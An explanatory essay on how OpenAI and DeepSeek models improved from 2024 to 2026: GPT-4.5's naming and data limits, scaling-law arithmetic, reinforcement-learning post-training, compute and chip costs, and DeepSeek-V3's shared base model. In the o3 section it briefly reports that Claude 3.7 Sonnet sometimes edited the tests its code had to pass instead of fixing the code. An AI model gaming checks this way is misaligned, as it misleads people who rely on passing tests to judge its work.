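Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. According to Kahn, the model never improved enough across the board to justify that name, so OpenAI appeared to choose one that suggested a smaller step. In December, the Journal had also treated Orion and GPT-5 as the same project.

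The OpenAI team explained the numbering differently. In the conversation that Lockwood transcribed, one of them confirmed the convention that each whole number represents a hundredfold increase in compute. Half a step is the square root of 100, or a tenfold increase, so GPT-4.5 is the right name for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI had originally planned to call this model GPT-5, which it would not have done if it had followed the convention strictly from the start. It may have hoped that better training methods would make up the difference, or it may have applied the convention only after seeing the results.

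The account of the original plan comes from anonymous former employees, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. It seems likely to be true because the Journal's reporting matches it.

 If the former employees are right, the wait for the next generation was shorter than the version numbers suggest.

| What counts as the generation after GPT-4 | Model | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported original plan | Orion, released as GPT-4.5 | 716 |
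| The next whole number | GPT-5 | 877 |
| A hundredfold increase in training compute | neither | no such model by August 2025 |

Under the first two rules, the wait was shorter than the 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Under the third, GPT-5's release did not end the wait, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### The shortage of text

The usual explanation in 2024 was that AI labs were running out of good text to train on. OpenAI's researchers gave this as one reason for Orion's small gains, according to The Decoder's account of the November report, and the company had set up a team under Nick Ryder to deal with the shortage.

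The argument is that making good use of more compute takes more data, and companies can't expand the supply of internet text the way they can buy more chips. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites a 2022 result known as Chinchilla, which found that the best use of four times as much compute is a model twice as large trained on twice as much data. Model size and data should therefore both grow with the square root of compute. tmychow cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. By this rule, a model with ten times the compute should be trained on about 41 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times the compute on about 130 trillion.

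Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a talk at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024 that scaling up pretraining data was starting to reach its limits, as Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) reported. He predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet", according to the transcript in xiyuanyang-code's *Pre training Is Dead*. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, he had called the data situation "still quite good". His experience building the GPT models made his new view more credible, but his new company, Safe Superintelligence, stood to gain if the old method no longer favoured whoever had the most chips.

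The complaint in 2024 was that laboratories were short of *good* text they hadn't already used, not that all text had run out. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* cites a June 2024 paper's forecast that companies would exhaust public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

One way around this is synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. The Information reported that OpenAI had trained Orion partly on output from GPT-4 and o1, and that an employee worried Orion would come to resemble those models. In its launch post, OpenAI mentions "data derived from smaller models", but in connection with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer and better at conversation. This confirms that OpenAI used synthetic data, but not whether it used any in pretraining or whether the data harmed the model.

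The GPT-4.5 team's own public conversation is better confirmation that data was in short supply, at least in part. One member said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but from GPT-4.5 on it was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. The team still expected to find ways of learning more from the same text, gaining 10% or 20% at a time, much as engineers had done with compute.

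### Ten times the compute, or a hundred

Lockwood calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", but people were comparing a tenfold increase in scale with a hundredfold one. The tenfold increase should bring a smaller gain even if the scaling laws hold perfectly.

A scaling law describes how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls as training grows. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, the usual form is

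L = k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and k and α constants found by experiment. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 0.89, a fall of 11%, and a hundred times multiplies it by 0.79, a fall of 21%. It takes ten times the compute to get the first improvement and another ten times to get the second, which is slightly smaller.

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line. If ability rises steadily as the logarithm of the loss falls, then a score S follows

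S = a + b × log₁₀ C

and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. With tmychow's figures for GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and GPT-4, and a tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, the formula gives:

| Step | Increase in compute | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 83 times | 1.9b |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 times | 1.0b |
| From 20% of Orion's training to the end | 5 times | 0.7b |

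So GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 by about half as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. The last row covers the detail that caused so much alarm in November, that Orion was about as good as GPT-4 after 20% of its training. By then it had used about twice GPT-4's compute, so this result isn't surprising. Dataconomy was right that the rest of the run would bring a smaller gain than the earlier jump between generations, but 0.7b is still most of the gain a tenfold increase in compute could deliver. The employees who called Orion's gain "far smaller" gave no numbers, so we can't tell whether they meant half the earlier gain or a tenth of it.

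The reply and the data-shortage argument can be tested against each other because they lead to different predictions. The scaling laws assume that there is enough data, so GPT-4.5 should have scored below the line they predict if a lack of good text had badly hurt it, and on that line if the only trouble was that the step was small.

tmychow tried this with eight text models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods can't have changed much in so short a time, so most of the difference between the models should come from compute. tmychow fitted a line to their benchmark scores, extended it to GPT-4.5's compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on the line or slightly above it.

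This is decent evidence that pretraining still worked, though it depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes, for example, that a line fitted to Meta's models also applies to OpenAI's, and that the tenfold figure is accurate, when it could be off by a factor of two or three. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which had improved a lot since GPT-4. A commenter under the article pointed out that the effects of pretraining and post-training are very hard to separate without access to the base models. Good post-training could have raised GPT-4.5's scores to the line and hidden a weakness in its pretraining.

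Better training methods complicate the reply too. tmychow considers the possibility that they make compute four times as effective each year. Over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, that would turn a tenfold increase in compute into an effective increase of about 150 times. GPT-4 had benefited from nearly three years of such progress over GPT-3, so the expected gain rises only from about half of the gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to about 60% of it. But the report about the 20% mark becomes harder to explain. With twice GPT-4's compute and a year or more of better methods, Orion should have been clearly ahead of GPT-4 by that point, but employees reportedly found it only level. This may be because a partly trained model usually performs worse than a finished one that used the same compute. Otherwise, it hints that something, quite possibly the data, was holding Orion back.

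Even if the reply is entirely correct, each further gain of b points on a logarithmic curve costs ten times as much as the last. If GPT-4.5's run cost around $480 million, another step of the same size would cost nearly $5 billion at the same prices, and customers had already balked at paying for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning was producing larger gains in mathematics and programming on much smaller models, so OpenAI had a good reason to use its next chips for it, whether or not pretraining had stopped producing gains.

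tmychow expected the industry to come back to bigger base models eventually. Reinforcement learning has to cover many separate subjects, and long chains of reasoning are expensive to run, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer steps becomes the cheaper choice. OpenAI's next base trained from scratch was reportedly that of GPT-5.5, fourteen months after GPT-4.5.

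## From o1 to GPT-5: gains from post-training on smaller base models

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to get a better model from a larger base. Its reasoning models improved much faster. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, more than five months before GPT-4.5. It followed with o1, o3, GPT-5 and updates that reached GPT-5.4 in March 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI built all of these on base models smaller than GPT-4.5's.

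### What o1 gained over GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, compares the model with GPT-4o. The post reports percentages for a single attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

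The gains were uneven. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o already scored 88%, and the new models scored only three or four points higher. On GPQA, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, presumably because the physics questions involve more calculation. Human testers strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics and programming, but not for some language tasks.

OpenAI didn't name o1's base model in the post. In the SemiAnalysis article *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relays the same account from The Information, and AI Futures Project, an outside group, reached the same conclusion. The attribution therefore counts as reported, and it's one of the safer ones. If it's correct, the table is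 close to a before-and-after test of reasoning training on a single base model.

### How reinforcement learning raises ability

The training is a loop, which Patel and Kourabi describe roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory collects tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests.
2. The model attempts each task several times, writing out its reasoning. Researchers call each attempt a rollout, and they may use anything from a few to hundreds per task.
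3. The checker gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the loop starts again.

One widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. In its simplest form, the signal for attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ the average score of the group. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the reasoning in the two correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other six less likely. (The full algorithm also adjusts for how widely the scores vary.)

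If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Laboratories therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time. The base model still matters because a very weak one would almost never produce a correct attempt to learn from.

Finding suitable tasks takes a lot of work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public project that turns old software repairs into training tasks. It started with about 450,000 proposed changes to programs on GitHub, the code-sharing site. It accepted a repair only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards and nothing else broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the proposed changes.

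None of this adds parameters to the model. It does change how the model uses them. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its own mistakes and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. All of that takes more text, and longer answers use more compute. At about two operations per parameter for each token, an answer costs roughly

2 × P × T

operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in the answer. Ten times as many tokens therefore means about ten times as much computation on a question, with the same base. A base ten times larger would also use about ten times as much computation per token, but the laboratory would have to pretrain it first.

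*How well does RL scale*, an essay on the limits of this kind of training, attributes most of the initial gain from reasoning models to the extra compute they could use to think longer when answering, although the training itself also gave a notable boost. OpenAI's results fit this fairly well. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, by only about four points. o1 went from 74% with one attempt to 83% with 64, and to 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000.

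OpenAI got the improvement without paying for a larger pretraining run, but it had to pay for longer answers every time someone used the model.

### Why it was cheap at first

At the old ratio of 100 units of pretraining compute to 1 unit of post-training compute, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301. Epoch AI argues that, with the new methods, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

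The sums were small for companies of this size. In January 2025, in a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. In June, Patel and Kourabi still considered spending on reinforcement learning generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis later estimated that, by the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had probably used less than 5% as much compute on the model's post-training as on its pretraining.

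Even a small amount of training data can be expensive. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training a Qwen model, but Patel and Kourabi point out that each question had to be new, hard and still solvable by the model, and checking this means running the model many times. They also report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites to train its ChatGPT agent, and put the usual price at about $20,000 each. That comes to several million dollars for one kind of task, though OpenAI can reuse the sites for later models.

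### o3 and its two versions

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with impressive test results. In February 2025 it said it wouldn't release o3 separately, but it reversed that decision in April and released o3 alongside the smaller o4-mini on 16 April. OpenAI (2025) reported that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work on difficult real-world tasks than in o1's. It also claimed that o3 set new records on Codeforces, SWE-bench (software repair) and MMMU (questions with images). On the 2025 AIME, o3 did better than o1 for the same cost.

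OpenAI said that in developing o3 it had increased both training compute and thinking time by another factor of ten. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini* reports this as more than ten times o1's training compute, which makes o3 sound like a much bigger project. OpenAI was discussing reinforcement learning, so the increase in training compute probably applied only to that stage. If reinforcement learning had accounted for 1 of every 101 units of o1's training compute, a tenfold increase would have raised the total by only about 9%. Epoch AI also lists o3 among the models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

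OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced, as it confirmed to the organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. The released version scored much lower on that test. There are two accounts of what happened between the announcement and the release.

Two people involved in its development told The Information that the gains largely vanished when researchers turned the original into a chat version. One source called the chat version "dumbed down", according to The Decoder. In this account, GPT-4o was the base throughout.

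AI Futures Project suspects, based on knowledge cutoffs and prices, that OpenAI changed the base model. It thinks the December model was a post-trained GPT-4o and the April model a post-trained GPT-4.1, which was cheaper to run. It also notes that the December model used about 100 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as the released model, far too much for a commercial product. That difference alone could explain much of the drop in the puzzle score, whichever base model OpenAI used.

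Both accounts could be partly right. If OpenAI made GPT-4.1 by continuing to pretrain GPT-4o, people might use either name for the base of o3. For now, GPT-4o is the reported base of the released o3, while GPT-4.1 is an inference.

More reinforcement learning also had a side effect. o3 became known for making things up, and Patel and Kourabi think the way its answers were scored in training was partly responsible. A checker that rewards only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach it, and the model may carry that bad reasoning into other subjects. A similar problem occurs in programming, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests its code was supposed to pass instead of fixing the code.

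### GPT-5 and its updates

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. It is a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them, so "GPT-5's base model" could refer to more than one model. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) show how far post-training had taken the company's models beyond GPT-4.5, which had a much larger base than GPT-4o but no comparable reasoning training.

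| Test | GPT-4.5 | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 77.3% | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7% (2024) | 74.4% (2024) | 94.6% (2025) |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | not given | 74.9% |

The AIME figures come from different years' exams, and GPT-5 pro is a version that uses more reasoning time, so the table shows only roughly how large the gains were. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved about twice as many problems as GPT-4.5.

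OpenAI also found that GPT-5's reasoning model did better than o3 while using 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, so if the two models are the same size, GPT-5 needed between a fifth and a half of the computation to write an answer. Its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. In one test, researchers removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had evidently reduced the side effects of o3's training, at least on its own tests.

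In GPT-5's safety report, OpenAI describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public internet text, data from partners and material from users and human trainers. Epoch AI infers that the base model was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Kourabi and Patel write, without giving a source, that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Just before the launch, The Decoder relayed a report that GPT-5 would be more capable than GPT-4o without using much more compute. This suggests that the two models are roughly similar in size but doesn't show that they share a base.

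OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, graders judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. In August, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on an internal test covering more than 40 occupations. It didn't name that test, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

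GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff conflicts with the simplest version of the GPT-4o claim. OpenAI gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, more than 15 months after GPT-4o came out, so the original GPT-4o base can't have contained the newest data. If OpenAI did start from GPT-4o, it must have continued pretraining on a good deal of newer text as well as doing post-training. Kourabi and Patel credit 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and reinforcement learning alone, but "alone" is probably too strong, because they also describe how OpenAI feeds new data into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training.

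The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that no release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a fully retrained base, though some may have had continued pretraining.

| Model | Reported base | Inferred base |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o (Patel and Kourabi) | GPT-4o (AI Futures Project) |
| o3, as released | GPT-4o (The Decoder) | GPT-4.1 (AI Futures Project) |
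| GPT-5 | GPT-4o (Kourabi and Patel) | smaller than GPT-4.5's (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o (Kourabi and Patel) | for GPT-5.2, at least continued pretraining, from its cutoff |
| GPT-5.4 | not fully retrained (The Next Web) | |

### Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5

In September 2025 Epoch AI tried to explain why OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It estimated that the new reasoning methods let a laboratory cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten and still get the same performance. It illustrated this with round numbers:

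| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods, GPT-4.5's scale | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, smaller base | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The second model costs about a ninth as much to train and performs equally well overall. Any further spending on post-training would make it better than the first, and Epoch AI thinks this is roughly how GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5.

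The dollar figures are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI spent. In its notes, Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, which would still be more than twice the figure in its illustration. The argument depends on the ratio, but Epoch AI calls that a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks. On a test like SimpleQA, which mostly measures factual recall, a smaller base model would probably need much more post-training to match a larger one. The totals also leave out the cost of experiments, so developing GPT-5 may well have cost more than developing GPT-4.5.

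This explains why OpenAI could use a smaller base, but it could also have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, perhaps with better results. In November 2024 The Information suggested that OpenAI might do this with Orion. Epoch AI thinks time was the main obstacle. The new methods required many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and each experiment takes longer on a bigger model because reinforcement learning generates so many attempts. If GPT-4.5 was about five times the size of GPT-4o, as AI Futures Project guessed, an attempt of the same length would have used about five times the compute.

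Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Transformer argues that waiting another year for a larger model was possible but too risky for OpenAI. Lower running costs may also have made the smaller base attractive. Epoch AI is less sure that cost was a reason, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into one that was cheaper to run.

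Epoch AI also warned that the growth in post-training couldn't last for "much more than a year". It cites an estimate that laboratories could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. Applied to the figures in its illustration, that gives:

| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
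| 8 | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million |
| 12 | $20 million | $2 billion | $2.02 billion |

Total training compute grows about 92-fold in a year, while the largest training runs grow only about fivefold. At the start, tripling post-training compute adds 18% to the total. By month eight, tripling it nearly triples the total, so scaling up post-training no longer takes little extra compute. From then on, a laboratory has to choose between using more compute for reinforcement learning and using more for a larger base model.

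Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It said shortages of good text or reinforcement-learning tasks might prevent this. It also noted that it is hard to decide whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that wrote its training data. GPT-5.5, which reportedly has a new base model, came out seven months after the warning. That timing is consistent with the warning, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for retraining.

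### The chips for a hundredfold increase

The next step in pretraining was also held up by a shortage of chips. Transformer reports estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI, starting from the leaked figure of about 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4. A model with 100 times the compute, trained over the same 90 to 100 days, would need

25,000 × 100 = 2.5 million A100s

You considers the newer H100 about three times as good, so

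2.5 million ÷ 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

or about 800,000 in round numbers. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025.

Transformer also gives a lower figure, at least 200,000 chips and probably more, but for a smaller run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10²⁷ is only 40 times as much. A run of that size would take about 300,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 95 days.

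OpenAI couldn't use all its chips for one run, because it had customers. One estimate cited by Transformer is that 44% of its compute went on inference. That leaves the equivalent of 280,000 chips for training and experiments combined, slightly fewer than the 10²⁷ run would need. For the full hundredfold run,

800,000 chips × 95 days ÷ 280,000 chips ≈ 271 days

or about nine months, with no experiments at all. If OpenAI had started on 1 January 2025, pretraining would have finished at the end of September, after GPT-5's actual release and before any post-training. This is also an optimistic calculation, since it treats every GPU as an H100 and ignores the difficulty of linking separate sites. Only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought to be large enough to hold even the 10²⁷ run on its own.

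You thought tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold model was therefore delayed partly by the need for more data centres, which companies were building quickly. Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of the year, though Epoch AI expected that number to include older chips. You still didn't expect a new 10²⁷ run until 2027.

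But the shortage explains only why there was no *much larger* base model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or 8 to 20% of OpenAI's stock in early 2025. The company could have trained another base model of that size during the year, or a smaller one with newer data and better methods. If it released neither before GPT-5.5, either it preferred to use the compute elsewhere or its attempts went badly.

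### Had OpenAI failed at pretraining since GPT-4o?

SemiAnalysis thought that OpenAI had run into technical trouble. On 28 November 2025 it published *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article about Google's AI chips, which Google had used to train Gemini 3. The article called pretraining a frontier model the hardest challenge for AI hardware. It said that OpenAI, unlike Google, had not finished "a successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed" for any new frontier model after GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

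OpenAI has completed a pretraining run since GPT-4o. The run was for GPT-4.5 and was the company's largest so far. Shortening the original sentence to "OpenAI hasn't completed a pretraining run since GPT-4o" therefore makes it false. The full version is true only if GPT-4.5 fails one of the sentence's other conditions.

Of these terms, "broadly deployed" best supports SemiAnalysis's claim. Developers could use GPT-4.5 for four and a half months, and paying ChatGPT users had it until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so it was a real release, but a short and expensive one. Whether it was "successful" depends on the standard. GPT-4.5 disappointed customers, but tmychow's comparison put it on or slightly above the line that scaling laws predicted. On "frontier", OpenAI itself said on launch day that GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model, then deleted the sentence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's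 *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* more fairly summarizes GPT-4.5 as a model that scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten and "was then quietly retired".

So the claim is defensible as written, but it's weak evidence of a technical failure. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4.5 simply because it cost too much to run. The Information's 2025 reporting is better evidence of trouble. According to The Decoder's account, OpenAI had made changes to pretraining that worked on small models but not on larger ones. That report was about Orion, though, so it describes the difficulties behind GPT-4.5, not a second failure after it. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems", which suggests the problems had lasted well into 2025. But Patel also co-wrote the November article, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

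GPT-4.1 could be a second exception. AI Futures Project treats it as a separate base model and thinks OpenAI built the released o3 on it. If so, OpenAI completed another useful pretraining run after GPT-4o and released the result to millions of ChatGPT users. SemiAnalysis's claim would then hold only if that run wasn't "full-scale", and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's size.

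## DeepSeek-V3: a year of releases on one documented base model

Outsiders still can't be certain which base model OpenAI used for GPT-5, but they mostly don't have to guess with DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights and technical reports on how it trained them. Its main releases from December 2024 to December 2025 all seem to go back to a single pretraining run.

### Which releases share the base

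| Release | Date | Base model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | V3-Base, trained from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens | documented |
| R1 | January 2025 | V3-Base | documented |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | V3-Base | inferred |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | V3-Base | inferred |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | V3-Base plus 839 billion tokens | documented |
| V3.1-Terminus | September 2025 | the same as V3.1 | documented |
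| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | V3.1's base plus 946 billion tokens | documented |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | the same as V3.2-Exp | documented |
| V4-Flash and V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | two new bases, trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens | documented |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names V3-Base as the starting point for R1, DeepSeek's first big reasoning model. According to DeepSeek's model cards, V3.1 was built from the original V3 checkpoint (its saved weights), and Terminus, an update that mainly fixed problems users had reported, has the same base as V3.1.

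The evidence that the March and May updates used V3-Base is only indirect. V3-0324 has the same number of parameters as V3, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). When DeepSeek made V3.1 in August, it went back to the original V3 checkpoint, which it would have had little reason to do if it had trained a better base in the spring.

V3.1 and V3.2 are borderline cases because they involved continued pretraining. DeepSeek used the extra tokens to prepare the model for longer texts in V3.1 and to change how it handles them in V3.2. These tokens total 1.8 trillion, or 12% of the original 14.8 trillion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls the result a "new base model", and AI Futures Project would presumably agree. By the European Commission's standard, every row in the table except the last is the same model.

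The extra pretraining hardly changed the base model's scores, which DeepSeek measures before any post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, V3-Base scored 64.4% in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and V3.2's base scored 65.5% when DeepSeek tested it again for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Between the two reports, the score fell from 61.6% to 60.5% on MATH, a mathematics test, and from 65.2% to 62.8% on HumanEval, a programming test. DeepSeek's testing software changes over time, so a difference of a point or two means little. If the finished V3.2 is much better than the finished V3, most of the improvement very probably came from post-training.

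### What the training cost

V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, so the usual formula for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is between a sixth and an eighth of the usual estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek did this on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia built for China to comply with US export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

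At $2 per GPU-hour, the 2.8 million GPU-hours reported for V3 come to $5.6 million. As DeepSeek pointed out, that now-famous figure covers only the official training run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments. The GPU-hour count looks believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and data and gets about 2.5 million. It concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known scaling laws.

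R1 needed far more post-training than V3. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, which occupied 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and preparing its data took roughly 5,000 GPU-hours:

512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

or about $294,000 at the same rental price. For V3.2, the researchers say only that post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. If they mean V3's original pretraining run, that is more than 266,000 GPU-hours.

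| Post-training of | GPU-hours | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 alone | 46,000 | 1.7% |
| R1 and R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2 | more than 266,000 | more than 10% |

The share grew at least fiftyfold in the year between V3 and V3.2, but the V3 figure is misleadingly low. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write the reasoning examples for V3, and 5,000 GPU-hours is almost certainly too few to include training that model. Measured from R1 and R1-Zero together, the share may not have doubled.

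That is much slower than the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch AI thought possible. Eleven months of growth at Epoch's rate, starting from R1's level, would have brought post-training to about 31 times the cost of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers described the actual figure only as "exceeding 10%", so it was probably far lower. They also reported that performance kept rising as they spent more on reinforcement learning, and they expected further spending to help.

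Continued pretraining may have used more compute than post-training. DeepSeek hasn't published GPU-hours for it, but V3's figures allow a rough estimate. V3's main run used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Extending V3 to longer texts took 119,000 GPU-hours for about 126 billion tokens, or about five times as many per token. At those two rates, the 1.8 trillion extra tokens behind V3.1 and V3.2 would have taken between 320,000 and 1.7 million GPU-hours. So V3.2 took a lot of compute beyond V3's original training, even though its base scored about the same as before.

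### How far DeepSeek carried one base

DeepSeek has reported scores on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, the science test, throughout the series. Humanity's Last Exam is a newer and much harder test of expert knowledge. The V3.1 and V3.2 scores below are for the models' reasoning modes, and the V4 scores are for the highest reasoning effort.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
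|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 75.9% | 59.1% | not given |
| V3.1 | 84.8% | 80.1% | 15.9% |
| V3.1-Terminus | 85.0% | 80.7% | 21.7% |
| V3.2 | 85.0% | 82.4% | 25.1% |
| V4-Flash (new base) | 86.2% | 88.1% | 34.8% |
| V4-Pro (new base) | 87.5% | 90.1% | 37.7% |

DeepSeek raised its GPQA score by 23 points in a year without a new pretraining run from scratch, and most of that gain had come by August. V4-Pro, which has a new base model, added less than eight points, but there was less room left to improve. Counting wrong answers gives a fairer comparison. V3.2 made 57% fewer than V3 had a year earlier, and V4-Pro, released about five months after V3.2, made 44% fewer than V3.2.

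All of these are DeepSeek's own measurements, and its settings varied. For example, V3.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam drops from 25.1% to 23.9% with the exam's official prompt. The largest difference is in the length limit. DeepSeek limited V3 to about 8,000 tokens of output but allowed V3.2 a total of 128,000 tokens, so some of the gain in the table comes from letting the model write more.

### Better training or longer answers?

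For R1-Zero, the effects of training and longer answers are almost impossible to separate. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer without it being told to write more. After about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped. The training had taught the model to make use of long answers, so neither would have done much without the other. Asking the trained model 16 times and taking its most common answer raised the score to 86.7% without further training.

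DeepSeek's distillation tests better separate the effect of training on R1's reasoning from the effect of writing longer answers. The company trained one copy of an older model, V2.5, on ordinary short solutions and another on examples derived from R1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the second copy scored 37.4%, compared with 31.1% for the first, and its answers were only 9% longer. On a mathematics test, it scored 83.2%, compared with 74.6%, but its answers were about twice as long. Training on R1's reasoning evidently improved the model's programming without making its answers much longer, but much of the mathematics gain could come from the extra length.

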